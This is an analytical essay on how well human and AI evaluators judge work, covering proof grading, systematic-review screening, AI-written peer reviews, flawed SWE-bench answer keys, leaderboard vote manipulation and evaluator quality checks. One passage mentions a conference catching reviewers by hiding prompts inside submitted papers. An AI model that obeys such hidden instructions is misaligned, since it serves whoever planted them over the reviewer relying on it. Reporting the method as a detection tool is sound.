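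The summaries also affect how to interpret the graders' agreement with each other. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate from this that each grader was wrong about 5 percent of the time, assuming the two judged independently. In general, a grader's error rate is half the disagreement rate, here 4.8 percent, plus the share of proofs on which both graders are wrong. If the graders judged independently, that share is only about 0.3 percent. But if a shared summary led both to overlook the error in 3 percent of proofs, each would be wrong on nearly 8 percent, and they would still agree on 90.4 percent.

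### Ranked lists in evidence reviews

Systematic reviewers mostly use AI to find relevant studies. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026) identified 111 health reviews that reported 134 uses of AI. Of those uses, 88 were for screening titles and abstracts and only five for rating the risk of bias. People remained involved in every review.

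The usual screening tool learns from records that a person has labelled as relevant or irrelevant. It moves the most promising records to the top of the list and re-sorts the rest as the person labels more.

This ranking could affect the screener's judgement. She may give a borderline study the benefit of the doubt near the top of the list, but reject the same study after rejecting 500 others. A low position is some evidence that a study is irrelevant, but the tool bases the ranking on the same abstract she is about to read. If the abstract describes a relevant study in unusual words, the tool may rank it low, and she may then read it with the least attention.

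A screener's mistakes can also affect which records she sees next. When she wrongly rejects a study, the tool may learn to rank similar studies lower. The loss can be larger if she doesn't have to screen every record. Suppose she may stop after 730 irrelevant records in a row, as in the exercise review by Tarantino and colleagues, and she has rejected 599 in a row when she reaches a relevant one. If she recognises it, the count returns to zero and she has to read at least 730 more records. If she misses it, she stops after rejecting another 130 and never sees any relevant studies further down.

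Abogunrin and colleagues counted how often reviewers used these tools, which doesn't show how large any of these effects are. To measure them, researchers could put known relevant records at random positions in the list and see whether screeners reject the same record more often when it appears lower down.

### Comparing AI ratings with a human consensus

Studies of risk-of-bias ratings usually treat people's agreed ratings as correct. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025), for example, checked ChatGPT-4o's ratings of 84 trials against the consensus of authors at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. The trials came from eight Cochrane reviews.

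| Cochrane rating | ChatGPT: low risk | ChatGPT: some concerns | ChatGPT: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Some concerns | 8 | 25 | 19 |
| High risk | 0 | 6 | 21 |

ChatGPT and Cochrane gave the same rating to 50 trials (60 percent), and neither rated a trial low-risk that the other rated high-risk. The weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.51. Taneri's abstract gives ChatGPT's sensitivity for high-risk trials as 53 percent, but the counts in the table give 78 percent (21 of 27). The lower figure is the share of ChatGPT's 40 high-risk ratings that matched Cochrane's, so the calculation seems to have swapped the two raters. ChatGPT found most of the trials that Cochrane rated high-risk, but it also gave that rating to many trials that Cochrane rated "some concerns".

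ChatGPT had only the published articles, while Cochrane's authors could also consult trial protocols and registries. Of the 84 trials, 60 came from one review of exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, so the result depends heavily on how that review's team rated trials.

*A new peer reviewer?* (Lettner, Ostojic and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study in which an experienced reviewer, a less experienced one and two AI models answered 13 questions about each of 13 orthopaedic trials. The abstract puts the models' agreement with the experienced reviewer at 64 and 68 percent, but these numbers match the correlation coefficients in the results. The published deviation rates imply that the models agreed with her on about 82 percent of answers, and that the less experienced reviewer did so on 89 percent. The models agreed with each other on 91 percent.

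Both models gave the same answers as the expert about whether the trials measured outcomes reliably and in the same way for each group. They disagreed with her on 5 of the 13 trials about whether the people measuring outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. Articles often report such details indirectly or in an appendix, and Lettner and colleagues acknowledge that the expert sometimes struggled with them too. Because the study used only one expert as the reference, it can't show whether she or the models were right.

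Neither study shows that the human ratings were correct. Taneri cites work in which kappas between human raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews. Discussion can correct some individual mistakes, but not errors that everyone on the team makes.

Testing AI tools against a human consensus can favour the less accurate tool. Suppose a team's consensus on whether trials are high-risk is right 80 percent of the time. A tool that is right 90 percent of the time, with mistakes independent of the team's, would match the consensus on only 74 percent of trials (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A second tool that imitates the consensus, including its mistakes, might match it on 90 percent of trials but would be right on only 74 percent, provided it departed from the consensus at random.

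*Just Ask the Model*, a study of 60 economics and social-science papers, instead uses agreement between individual human evaluators as the benchmark. Agreement on the papers' overall quality was at least as high between the AI model GPT-5 Pro and people as between one person and another. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't treat any one person's verdict as the truth, but the benchmark can be low. If two people's scores correlate at 0.35, a scorer that measured what they have in common without noise would correlate with each of them at √0.35 (about 0.59). A model can therefore match the level of agreement between people while missing much of what their scores have in common. That common part may also include biases, such as a preference for fashionable methods.

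Taneri suggests that an AI system could rate each trial first and people could then check its ratings and explanations. This would save time, but people would see the AI's rating before forming their own, so high agreement with the AI would be weak evidence that the rating was correct.

### Whether AI writes better peer reviews than people

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. Another company's model, GPT-5.5, then compared the human and AI reviews.

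Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged ten randomly selected pairs, preferred it 87 percent of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgements. King and Worthington also report that the proportion of incorrect claims was about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and that the AI reviews contained no invented sources.

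One objection is that AI models have similar preferences, so a model from another company isn't an independent judge. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that different AI reviewers' scores for papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.15 with human scores. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, argued that King and Worthington did not test whether their judges preferred the AI reviews for their form or their substance.

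The 28 October version of the paper describes such a test. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. This answers only part of the objection, because if AI models also share the view that a good review should cover every possible problem, GPT-5.5 would favour Claude's reviews in any prose style. The editors' verdicts are better evidence against that explanation, although ten papers are a small sample.

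Heng Li also points out that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as their authors or dedicated reviewers would have. An editor can tell from a review alone whether it is clear and constructive, but not whether it has missed the paper's main flaw. Checking a review's claims against the manuscript reveals false criticisms but not missing ones.

The task may also have suited AI. The service told its reviewers to comment on everything that might help the author rather than concentrate on whether a journal should publish the paper. Musgrave argues that good peer review instead identifies the few most important points. King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether authors improved their papers by following the AI's suggestions.

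In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists evaluated reviews of 82 papers from their own subfields. They rated every criticism on whether it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, taking almost six hours per paper on average. They judged that 60.0 percent of the criticisms from an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 met all three standards, compared with 48.2 percent of those from each paper's highest-rated human reviewer.

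The design gave AI some advantages. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reviewers made 8.8 on average. A person who added a list of typing errors to a good review would have lowered her own score. The AI reviewers also had to support each criticism with quotations, and evidence was one of the three standards. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to the judges not knowing the papers. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human.

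The AAAI survey asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

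The survey was voluntary, and only 575 of the 5,834 responses were authors' ratings of AI reviews. Everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and most of those asked said they had expected AI reviews to be useful. The AI reviews also had no scores, so an author whose paper had just been rejected had more reason to resent the human reviewers. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members. But resentment can't be the whole explanation, because even authors whose papers were accepted rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

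Other studies mostly favour human reviewers. Li describes work by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Pichappan had five experts score reviews of 62 conference papers, and human reviews averaged 3.98 compared with 3.15 for AI ones, though one of the four AI systems was ChatGPT 3.5, which was already very old. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But they also cite a comparison at a cardiology journal in which two editors who didn't know the source of the reviews preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

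Older models sometimes score higher than human reviewers. In preliminary results from *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues), models from 2024 and 2025 scored 4.12 out of 5 for identifying a paper's strengths and weaknesses, while human reviewers scored 2.70. These results cover only five papers and reflect the opinion of one editor, who may have valued different things from an author or a specialist.

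Li grants that authors may prefer whichever review gives them less work. He adds that journals normally require authors to answer every point in a human review, but AAAI didn't require this for the AI review. Authors may welcome 30 optional suggestions but be much less pleased if they have to answer each one in writing.

### Which human weaknesses AI help repairs

AI reviewers are most useful for finding problems that people miss. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in the 82-paper study had no close match in any human review, and AI models found far more planted errors in clinical trials than earlier human reviewers had. In the AAAI survey, 46.6 percent of committee members agreed that the AI review found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4 percent agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

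AI can also make the quality of reviews more even. Authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AAAI's AI reviews than for its human reviews. But a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does. In the 82-paper study, 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3 percent for human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers also used similar questions for very different papers. One of Claude's phrases, "how does the method handle", appeared in reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers.

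AI reviewers, like people, are swayed by presentation. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model a paper and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average, although nobody had done any new research. Some of that increase could be fair if the rewriting made the papers easier to understand. But an evaluator who used AI scores to correct for her own bias toward polished writing would often be relying on scores with the same bias.

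AI reviewers may also be too generous. In the same study, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. A referee who anchored on the AI scores would become more lenient.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores were better than scores from AI-written reviews at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher about 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the AI score. The conference used the human scores to decide which papers to accept, so this result doesn't show that people were better at recognising good research.

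## Evidence from evaluation systems in use

Records from journals, leaderboards and software projects show how evaluators behave when their decisions have consequences and they have other work to do. But nobody assigns authors, AI tools or workloads at random, so the records rarely show what caused a verdict. They also seldom show how often evaluators were wrong, because nobody knows the right answer. Benchmarks are a partial exception, since a second group of experts can check the first group's work.

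### Benchmarks that people had already checked

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The system succeeds if its fix passes two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the other checks that everything else still works.

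SWE-bench uses tests as its answer key, and many of those in the original 2023 version were unfair. Professional developers therefore screened the tasks for fair tests and clear descriptions, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers took part, with three checking each task. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI released 500 that it considered sound.

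OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests covered features the description didn't mention. One of these tasks described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

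OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved any of the 138 tasks in 64 attempts. Tasks with unfair tests are likely to end up in that group, so the 59.4 percent rate doesn't apply to the other 362. If none of those were flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16 percent. Epoch AI did its own review and called the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

Even a 16 percent share of flawed tasks matters when scores are high. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. If the 82 flawed tasks had been impossible, no system could have scored above 83.6 percent, so errors in the answer key may explain some of the apparent slowdown.

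Some systems solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized this parameter from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data.

The auditors looked at failures, so they could easily have missed tests with the opposite fault, letting wrong solutions pass, because models usually pass tasks with such tests. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, which suggests that this fault matters too.

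Checking by three developers per task can leave many flaws when the original material is poor. Suppose 200 of 300 tasks are flawed, each developer independently notices half of the flaws, and one objection is enough to remove a task. Together they would miss 25 flawed tasks, a fifth of the 125 that remain. If the developers tended to miss the same flaws, the flawed share would be higher.

Unfair tests are also easy to miss. The original fix passes them, so a developer who compares the tests with that fix sees nothing wrong. To notice the problem, she has to think of a different correct solution that would fail. By 2026, strong models were producing such solutions. On the task with three faults, OpenAI found that models often fixed the one described but failed the tests for the other two.

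OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

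The engineers formed their own view before seeing the AI analysis, which should have limited anchoring. However, they reviewed only flagged tasks, so they had reason to expect faults, which may have made their count too high. Nobody measured how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. On the other hand, no engineer looked at the 445 unflagged tasks, which may contain faults that the filter missed.

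Models can pass some of the tasks labelled "broken". The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, although a model that solved every task except those 249 would score only 66 percent. The engineers considered overly lenient tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and passing those tasks as well would bring the score to 75 percent. The best model must therefore also have passed tasks with other main faults, amounting to at least 5 percent of the benchmark. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

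OpenAI has an interest in these results, because blaming the test excuses its models' failures, but its explanation is plausible. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to allow for every other solution.

Answer keys in mathematics have similar flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them.

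### Votes on public leaderboards

A few votes can decide which chatbot comes first on a public leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. They estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In past data from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, changed which chatbot came first.

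This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues chose the votes that mattered most. The result mainly shows that the top two chatbots were almost tied. If a chatbot has won 1,000 of 2,000 votes, removing two of its losses raises its win rate from 50 to 50.05 percent, while the margin of error is about 2.2 points either way. A reader who accounted for that margin would not have treated first and second place as different. The two answers in the decisive comparisons also tended to be similar in content, so these votes weren't obvious mistakes.

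Rankings from MT-bench were harder to overturn, which Huang and colleagues think is likely due to its expert raters and carefully written questions. But how easily a ranking is overturned also depends on how far apart the chatbots' scores are, so a benchmark that compared less evenly matched systems would seem more robust whoever the raters were. Rankings based on AI judges were about as easy to overturn as those based on the public's votes.

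*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examined the problem of careless voters by measuring how rankings changed when some votes were arbitrary. It also points out that the platform's safeguards, such as bot detection and a daily limit on votes from one internet address, do more to stop bots than to identify careless voters.

If careless votes are spread evenly, they move every chatbot's share of the votes towards 50 percent but don't change the order on average. They can change the order if some chatbots get more of them. Suppose careful voters would give one chatbot 60 percent of the votes and another 59 percent. If a fifth of the votes in the first chatbot's comparisons are random, its share falls to 58 percent. If only a twentieth are random in the second chatbot's comparisons, its share falls to 58.6 percent, and the weaker chatbot moves ahead. This could happen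 if a well-publicised new chatbot attracted many casual visitors, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct it.

Dishonest votes do more damage because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. Using more than 100,000 real votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, calculated that manipulating under 2 percent of them could raise a chatbot two or three places, and manipulating about 10 percent could raise one by up to 20. These simulations on past data don't show that anyone has manipulated votes this way, but they suggest that a difference of two or three places is weak evidence of quality unless the platform can vouch for its voters.

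### Evaluators who hand the work to AI

Some evaluators pass the work to an AI system without saying so. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper on peer review, calls this "shadow AI" and notes that several journals and publishers restrict such tools. A 2025 report by Naddaf in *Nature*, cited in *More Versus Better*, said that an estimated 21 percent of reviews at a major AI conference were written entirely by AI.

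Estimates like this depend on software that classifies text as written by humans or by AI. In an independent test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, one such detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of human texts and missed between 0.45 and 3.8 percent of AI texts. With those error rates, an observed share of 21 percent would mean a true share of 21 to 22 percent. If reviewers edited AI-written reviews enough that the detector missed 30 percent of them, the true share would be about 30 percent.

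The figures from the journal *Organization Science* also came from Pangram. In *More Versus Better*, the editors' own report, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 6,957 submissions and the 10,389 reviews, going back to January 2021. The first two years serve as known-answer items, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and almost any AI label from that period is a false alarm. Pangram classified nearly all the submissions from those years as human.

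The journal's figure of over 30 percent for AI use in reviews counts every review with a score above 15 percent. The score measures wording, but an organisation mostly wants to know whether the reviewer or a chatbot did the judging. A reviewer could score zero after letting a chatbot find the faults and describing them herself, or score high after reading the paper closely and asking a chatbot to improve her English. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article, find better phrasing and write code, and the article scored 8.8 percent after heavy editing. ICML caught some reviewers in 2026 by hiding prompts in the papers, but this method only catches reviewers who give the file to a chatbot.

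When Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits, AI-assisted reviews still differed from others in readability and emphasis. They scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on attention to theory and about as much lower on attention to data. Differences between papers or a reviewer's lasting preference for theory can't explain this, but the reviewer being rushed that week could.

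The researchers found little evidence that AI-written reviews changed editors' decisions, and think editors very likely ignored them. Reviews written wholly by AI were associated with a rejection rate 3 percentage points higher than reviews with no AI text, but the 95 percent interval runs from 9 points lower to 15 points higher, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect.

### More submissions for the same judges

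*Organization Science* received 42 percent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Submissions with AI writing account for nearly all of the growth. The journal increased the number of deputy editors from six to eleven and of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

The extra editors kept the number of papers per person steady or reduced it, so the records don't show how judgement changes when each editor has far more to read. Doubling the number of editors may also have made decisions less consistent, because editors differ in how strict they are. The journal didn't have two editors judge the same paper independently, so there is no way to check whether this happened.

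Papers with a lot of AI writing did worse. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. Its last column includes only reviewed papers that were rejected or sent back for revision.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 15% |

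Gartenberg and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast, in which 11.9 percent of all submissions in the lowest band were invited to revise, compared with 3.2 percent in the highest. But nearly a third of the reviewed papers in the highest band had no decision, presumably because they were recent and still under review. Among papers with a decision, the gap is smaller, at 23 percent in the lowest band and 15 percent in the highest. The highest band has only 98 such papers, so its figure is also rough.

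The researchers think that editors responded to weaker research, probably without noticing the AI writing. Editors might instead have disliked the style, which was denser and harder to read. A third possibility is that the journal would have rejected papers by the heaviest AI users regardless of how they were written. When the researchers compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This supports the third explanation, but few authors may have submitted both kinds of paper, which would make a real effect hard to detect. Separating the three explanations would require a controlled experiment, like the tests of AI labels, that presents the same research in two writing styles.

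### Work that looks AI-made

Software maintainers have begun to label some contributions "AI slop", meaning low-value work produced with AI. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with this or a similar label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly count never exceeded five until mid-2025, but was 335 in July 2026.

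Projects merged only 11 of these changes. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours. An older study of ordinary changes found that projects also typically processed them in less than a day, but merged 85 percent of them.

Many maintainers gave reasons that someone else could check, such as code that didn't build (42 changes), an incorrect fix (64) or a duplicate of another change (76). In 117 cases, the only reason was that the change looked AI-made. In 439 cases, the maintainer gave no reason. That is a quarter of the closures by Raskin and colleagues' own count, although they write that most closures came without an explanation. Two projects supplied about 42 percent of the changes and 339 of the 439 unexplained cases, so closing changes without a reason may be a habit of a few teams more than of maintainers in general.

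A maintainer with little time can reasonably treat a change's appearance and its stated author as evidence. But her decision is hard to check if she records only a guess about where the change came from and nothing about the code. If she guesses wrong, a person who wrote the change by hand learns only that his work looks machine-generated.

No one knows how often this happens. Authors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9 percent of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 percent. Only 4.1 percent protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that the labels were mostly right, though a newcomer whose first contribution disappears within hours may leave without protesting, and an author who did use AI may protest anyway. The study also includes only changes that maintainers labelled, so it can't show how many AI-made changes they accepted without noticing, or whether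 they would have treated the same code differently under another name.

Ordinary readers voice similar suspicions. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer. Only 4.4 percent of the reviews contained an allegation that AI had written the book, but among reviews of books about generative AI the share was 35.1 percent (13 of 37). The subject may make readers more likely to suspect AI, or more of these books may be AI-written.

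Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content. The reviews alone can't show whether shallow writing made them suspect AI or suspicion made them look harder for shallow writing. Dibia found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing, while others pointed to evidence such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Reviews of books published before ChatGPT would provide a partial test of accuracy, because any claim that a modern chatbot wrote one of those books must be false.

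## Selecting, training and checking evaluators

The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus took four weeks to mark its 5,062 AI-written proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues describe how they chose, instructed and supervised the judges. Any organisation that hires evaluators has to make the same decisions, and can add some checks that this project did not use.

### Choosing the evaluators

The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The researchers contacted each judge personally to make sure they were qualified and motivated, and gave undergraduate problems only to judges who could mark them.

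This works for 13 people, but crowdsourcing platforms deal with thousands of strangers, so they often set a quiz of known-answer items instead. A short quiz keeps out most people who guess but lets through many mediocre candidates. If a quiz has 20 accept-or-reject items and allows up to four mistakes, someone who guesses has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. A candidate with a 10 percent error rate passes 96 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent error rate passes 63 percent of the time.

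How much expertise evaluators need depends on what they are asked to judge. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that non-experts can't reliably spot subtle but dangerous errors in clinical advice, but ordinary users may be better at judging whether an answer helped them. Personal traits are a poor guide for choosing evaluators, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education and politics explained very little of the inconsistency among raters.

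When experts are scarce, the review suggests having them label 50 to 100 items and using those labels to correct a much larger set of cheaper verdicts. The correction will be rough because error rates estimated from so few items are imprecise.

### Writing the instructions

The judges' instructions defined a correct proof as one that would earn at least five of the seven points in a full grading. They gave examples of faults that would lose a proof one point, such as a small calculation error or a missing special case that is easy to prove. They also listed faults that should make a proof fail, such as calling a step trivial when it isn't or generalising from a pattern without proof.

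Some graders in IMProofBench marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a cited theorem existed. The Open Proof Corpus addressed this mistake with a rule that judges had to accept any theorem they could immediately find online, and reject proofs that relied on sources they couldn't find. The judges had good reason to check citations, because Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 Olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for problems that had nothing to do with geometry.

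According to the review, rubrics often improve reliability because they replace a general impression with narrower questions. They don't remove differences in values, and the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly even with a calibrated rubric. Dekoninck and colleagues refined their rules with the judges' help, but they don't compare agreement before and after the changes, so it's unclear whether the changes helped.

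Judges also saw the official solution when there was one, which should make errors easier to spot. The researchers tested this effect only on AI judges, whose accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the gains was significant.

Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain or decline to grade a proof. An "unsure" option spares evaluators from guessing and shows where a second opinion would help, but it misses errors that evaluators don't suspect. Judges flagged fewer than 3 percent of the proofs as uncertain, while the researchers estimate that about 5 percent of verdicts were wrong. Even if every flagged verdict was wrong, more than a third of the wrong verdicts were not flagged.

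Judges could decline a proof that was too convoluted, so the score of a model that writes convoluted proofs might leave out some of its worst work. The paper doesn't report how many proofs judges declined.

### Calibration rounds and drift

Before the main work began, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Roughly 35 percent of the proofs had two graders each, and the researchers used the judges' questions and disagreements to fix ambiguities in the instructions. A calibration round like this takes much less work than correcting the grades after 5,000 proofs because half the judges read a rule differently.

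A coordinator, who was also one of the judges, reviewed disagreements throughout the project and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. Clearer instructions don't help judges catch such errors, and the *BMJ* trial suggests that training doesn't help for long.

Evaluators can also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient over time. The researchers had two people grade about 10 percent of all proofs, and the coordinator spoke to any evaluator with many discrepancies. Outside the pilot, that comes to roughly 100 proofs a week. The margin of error on a week's agreement rate would be about 6 percentage points, so a drop from 90 to 85 percent could easily be due to chance.

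Double grading also misses drift that all the judges share. If they all grow more lenient after weeks of reading AI proofs, they will still agree with each other. A change in the acceptance rate wouldn't reveal the drift either, because the mix of problems and AI systems also changed. It would be better to slip pilot proofs with settled verdicts back into the queue every week and see whether the judges still reach those verdicts.

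### Checks during the work

Known-answer items can show whether a particular evaluator is good enough, but telling a 10 percent error rate from a 20 percent one takes more of them than a typical quiz contains. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of items:

n = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

Here p₀ is the acceptable error rate, 0.10, and p₁ is the rate to detect, 0.20. A z₁ of 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable evaluator to 5 percent, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a bad one. The number of items needed is ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)/0.1)², or 69. A recommended correction for errors coming in whole numbers adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 10, for a total of 79. A 90 percent chance of catching a bad evaluator would take 112 items, including the correction.

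With 79 items, the organisation would flag anyone who gets 13 or more wrong. An evaluator with a 10 percent error rate has just under a 5 percent chance of being flagged, and one with a 20 percent error rate has an 82 percent chance. But if all 13 evaluators in a project had a 10 percent error rate, the chance of flagging at least one would be about 48 percent. A flag is therefore enough reason to review an evaluator's work, but not to dismiss her.

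These 79 items measure one error rate, so an organisation that wants to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately needs 79 flawed items and 79 sound ones for each evaluator. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, describes the trade-off for numerical estimates, in which more control items measure the workers better but leave them less time for the items the organisation cares about. For the Open Proof Corpus, even 79 items per judge would have added 1,027 gradings to the roughly 5,570 the judges did.

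Dekoninck and colleagues relied on double grading instead, and they mention no known-answer items. A double-graded proof is less informative about an individual judge than a known-answer item, because the other judge may be the one who is wrong. If the other judge errs on 5 percent of proofs, a judge with a 10 percent error rate will disagree with them on 14 percent, and a judge with a 20 percent error rate on 23 percent. Distinguishing those two error rates takes 106 shared proofs by the same formula, before the correction, compared with 69 known-answer items. The judges had about 78 shared proofs each on average. But each double-graded proof checks two judges at once and gives a more trustworthy label.

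Proofs from the calibration round would make good known-answer items because they contain errors that AI systems really made. The organisation would have to include errors that every pilot judge caught as well as errors that at least one missed, or the items would be harder than ordinary work.

Other checks are narrower. An attention check is a known-answer item so easy that only someone who isn't reading would fail it. Passing one therefore shows very little about whether an evaluator can find a subtle error. Repeated items measure only occasion noise, which is how much an evaluator's judgments of the same item vary from one time to another.

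An organisation can measure fatigue by placing known-answer items at random points in each session and comparing early errors with late ones. The review recommends limiting session length. The 13 judges averaged about 15 gradings a day if they worked every day for four weeks, and some did far more than others, so fatigue was possible. Time limits can also increase errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would probably have made fewer mistakes with more than three minutes per passage.

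### More items or more raters per item

An organisation with a fixed budget can buy many items with one rating each, or fewer items with several ratings each. If it wants a chatbot's average score, the variance of that average is

(item variance + noise variance / ratings per item) / number of items.

Adding items reduces both the variance that comes from the items and the variance that comes from noise, but adding raters per item reduces only the noise. Suppose single scores have a variance of 100, with 35 from the items and 65 from noise, and the organisation has resources equivalent to 1,200 ratings.

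| Ratings per item | Items cost nothing | Standard error | Each item costs as much as five ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 items | 0.29 | 200 items | 0.71 |
| 3 | 400 items | 0.38 | 150 items | 0.61 |
| 10 | 120 items | 0.59 | 80 items | 0.72 |

If items are free, one rating per item is best. Consistent with this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. If each item requires someone to write a question or run an expensive test, a few ratings per item are worth collecting.

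An organisation that wants to know how opinion divides needs many raters and a measure other than majority-vote accuracy. Suppose 60 percent of people call an answer harmful, and one AI system predicts 60 percent while another predicts 90. Both match the majority verdict, so they score the same on majority-vote accuracy. Total variation adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. It is 0 for the first system and 0.6 for the second, which is off by 0.3 on "harmful" and 0.3 on "not harmful". If five raters are used to estimate the actual share, the standard error on a share of 60 percent is 22 percentage points. With 100 raters it is 5.

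Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find the smallest budget, in total ratings, for reliably comparing two AI systems. They fitted a model to the spread of human ratings in real datasets, then simulated one system that reproduced that spread and another that mixed 30 percent noise into it. The first is better by construction, so a reliable evaluation should find a statistically significant difference. The table gives the smallest budget at which the evaluation found one, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

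| Dataset | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
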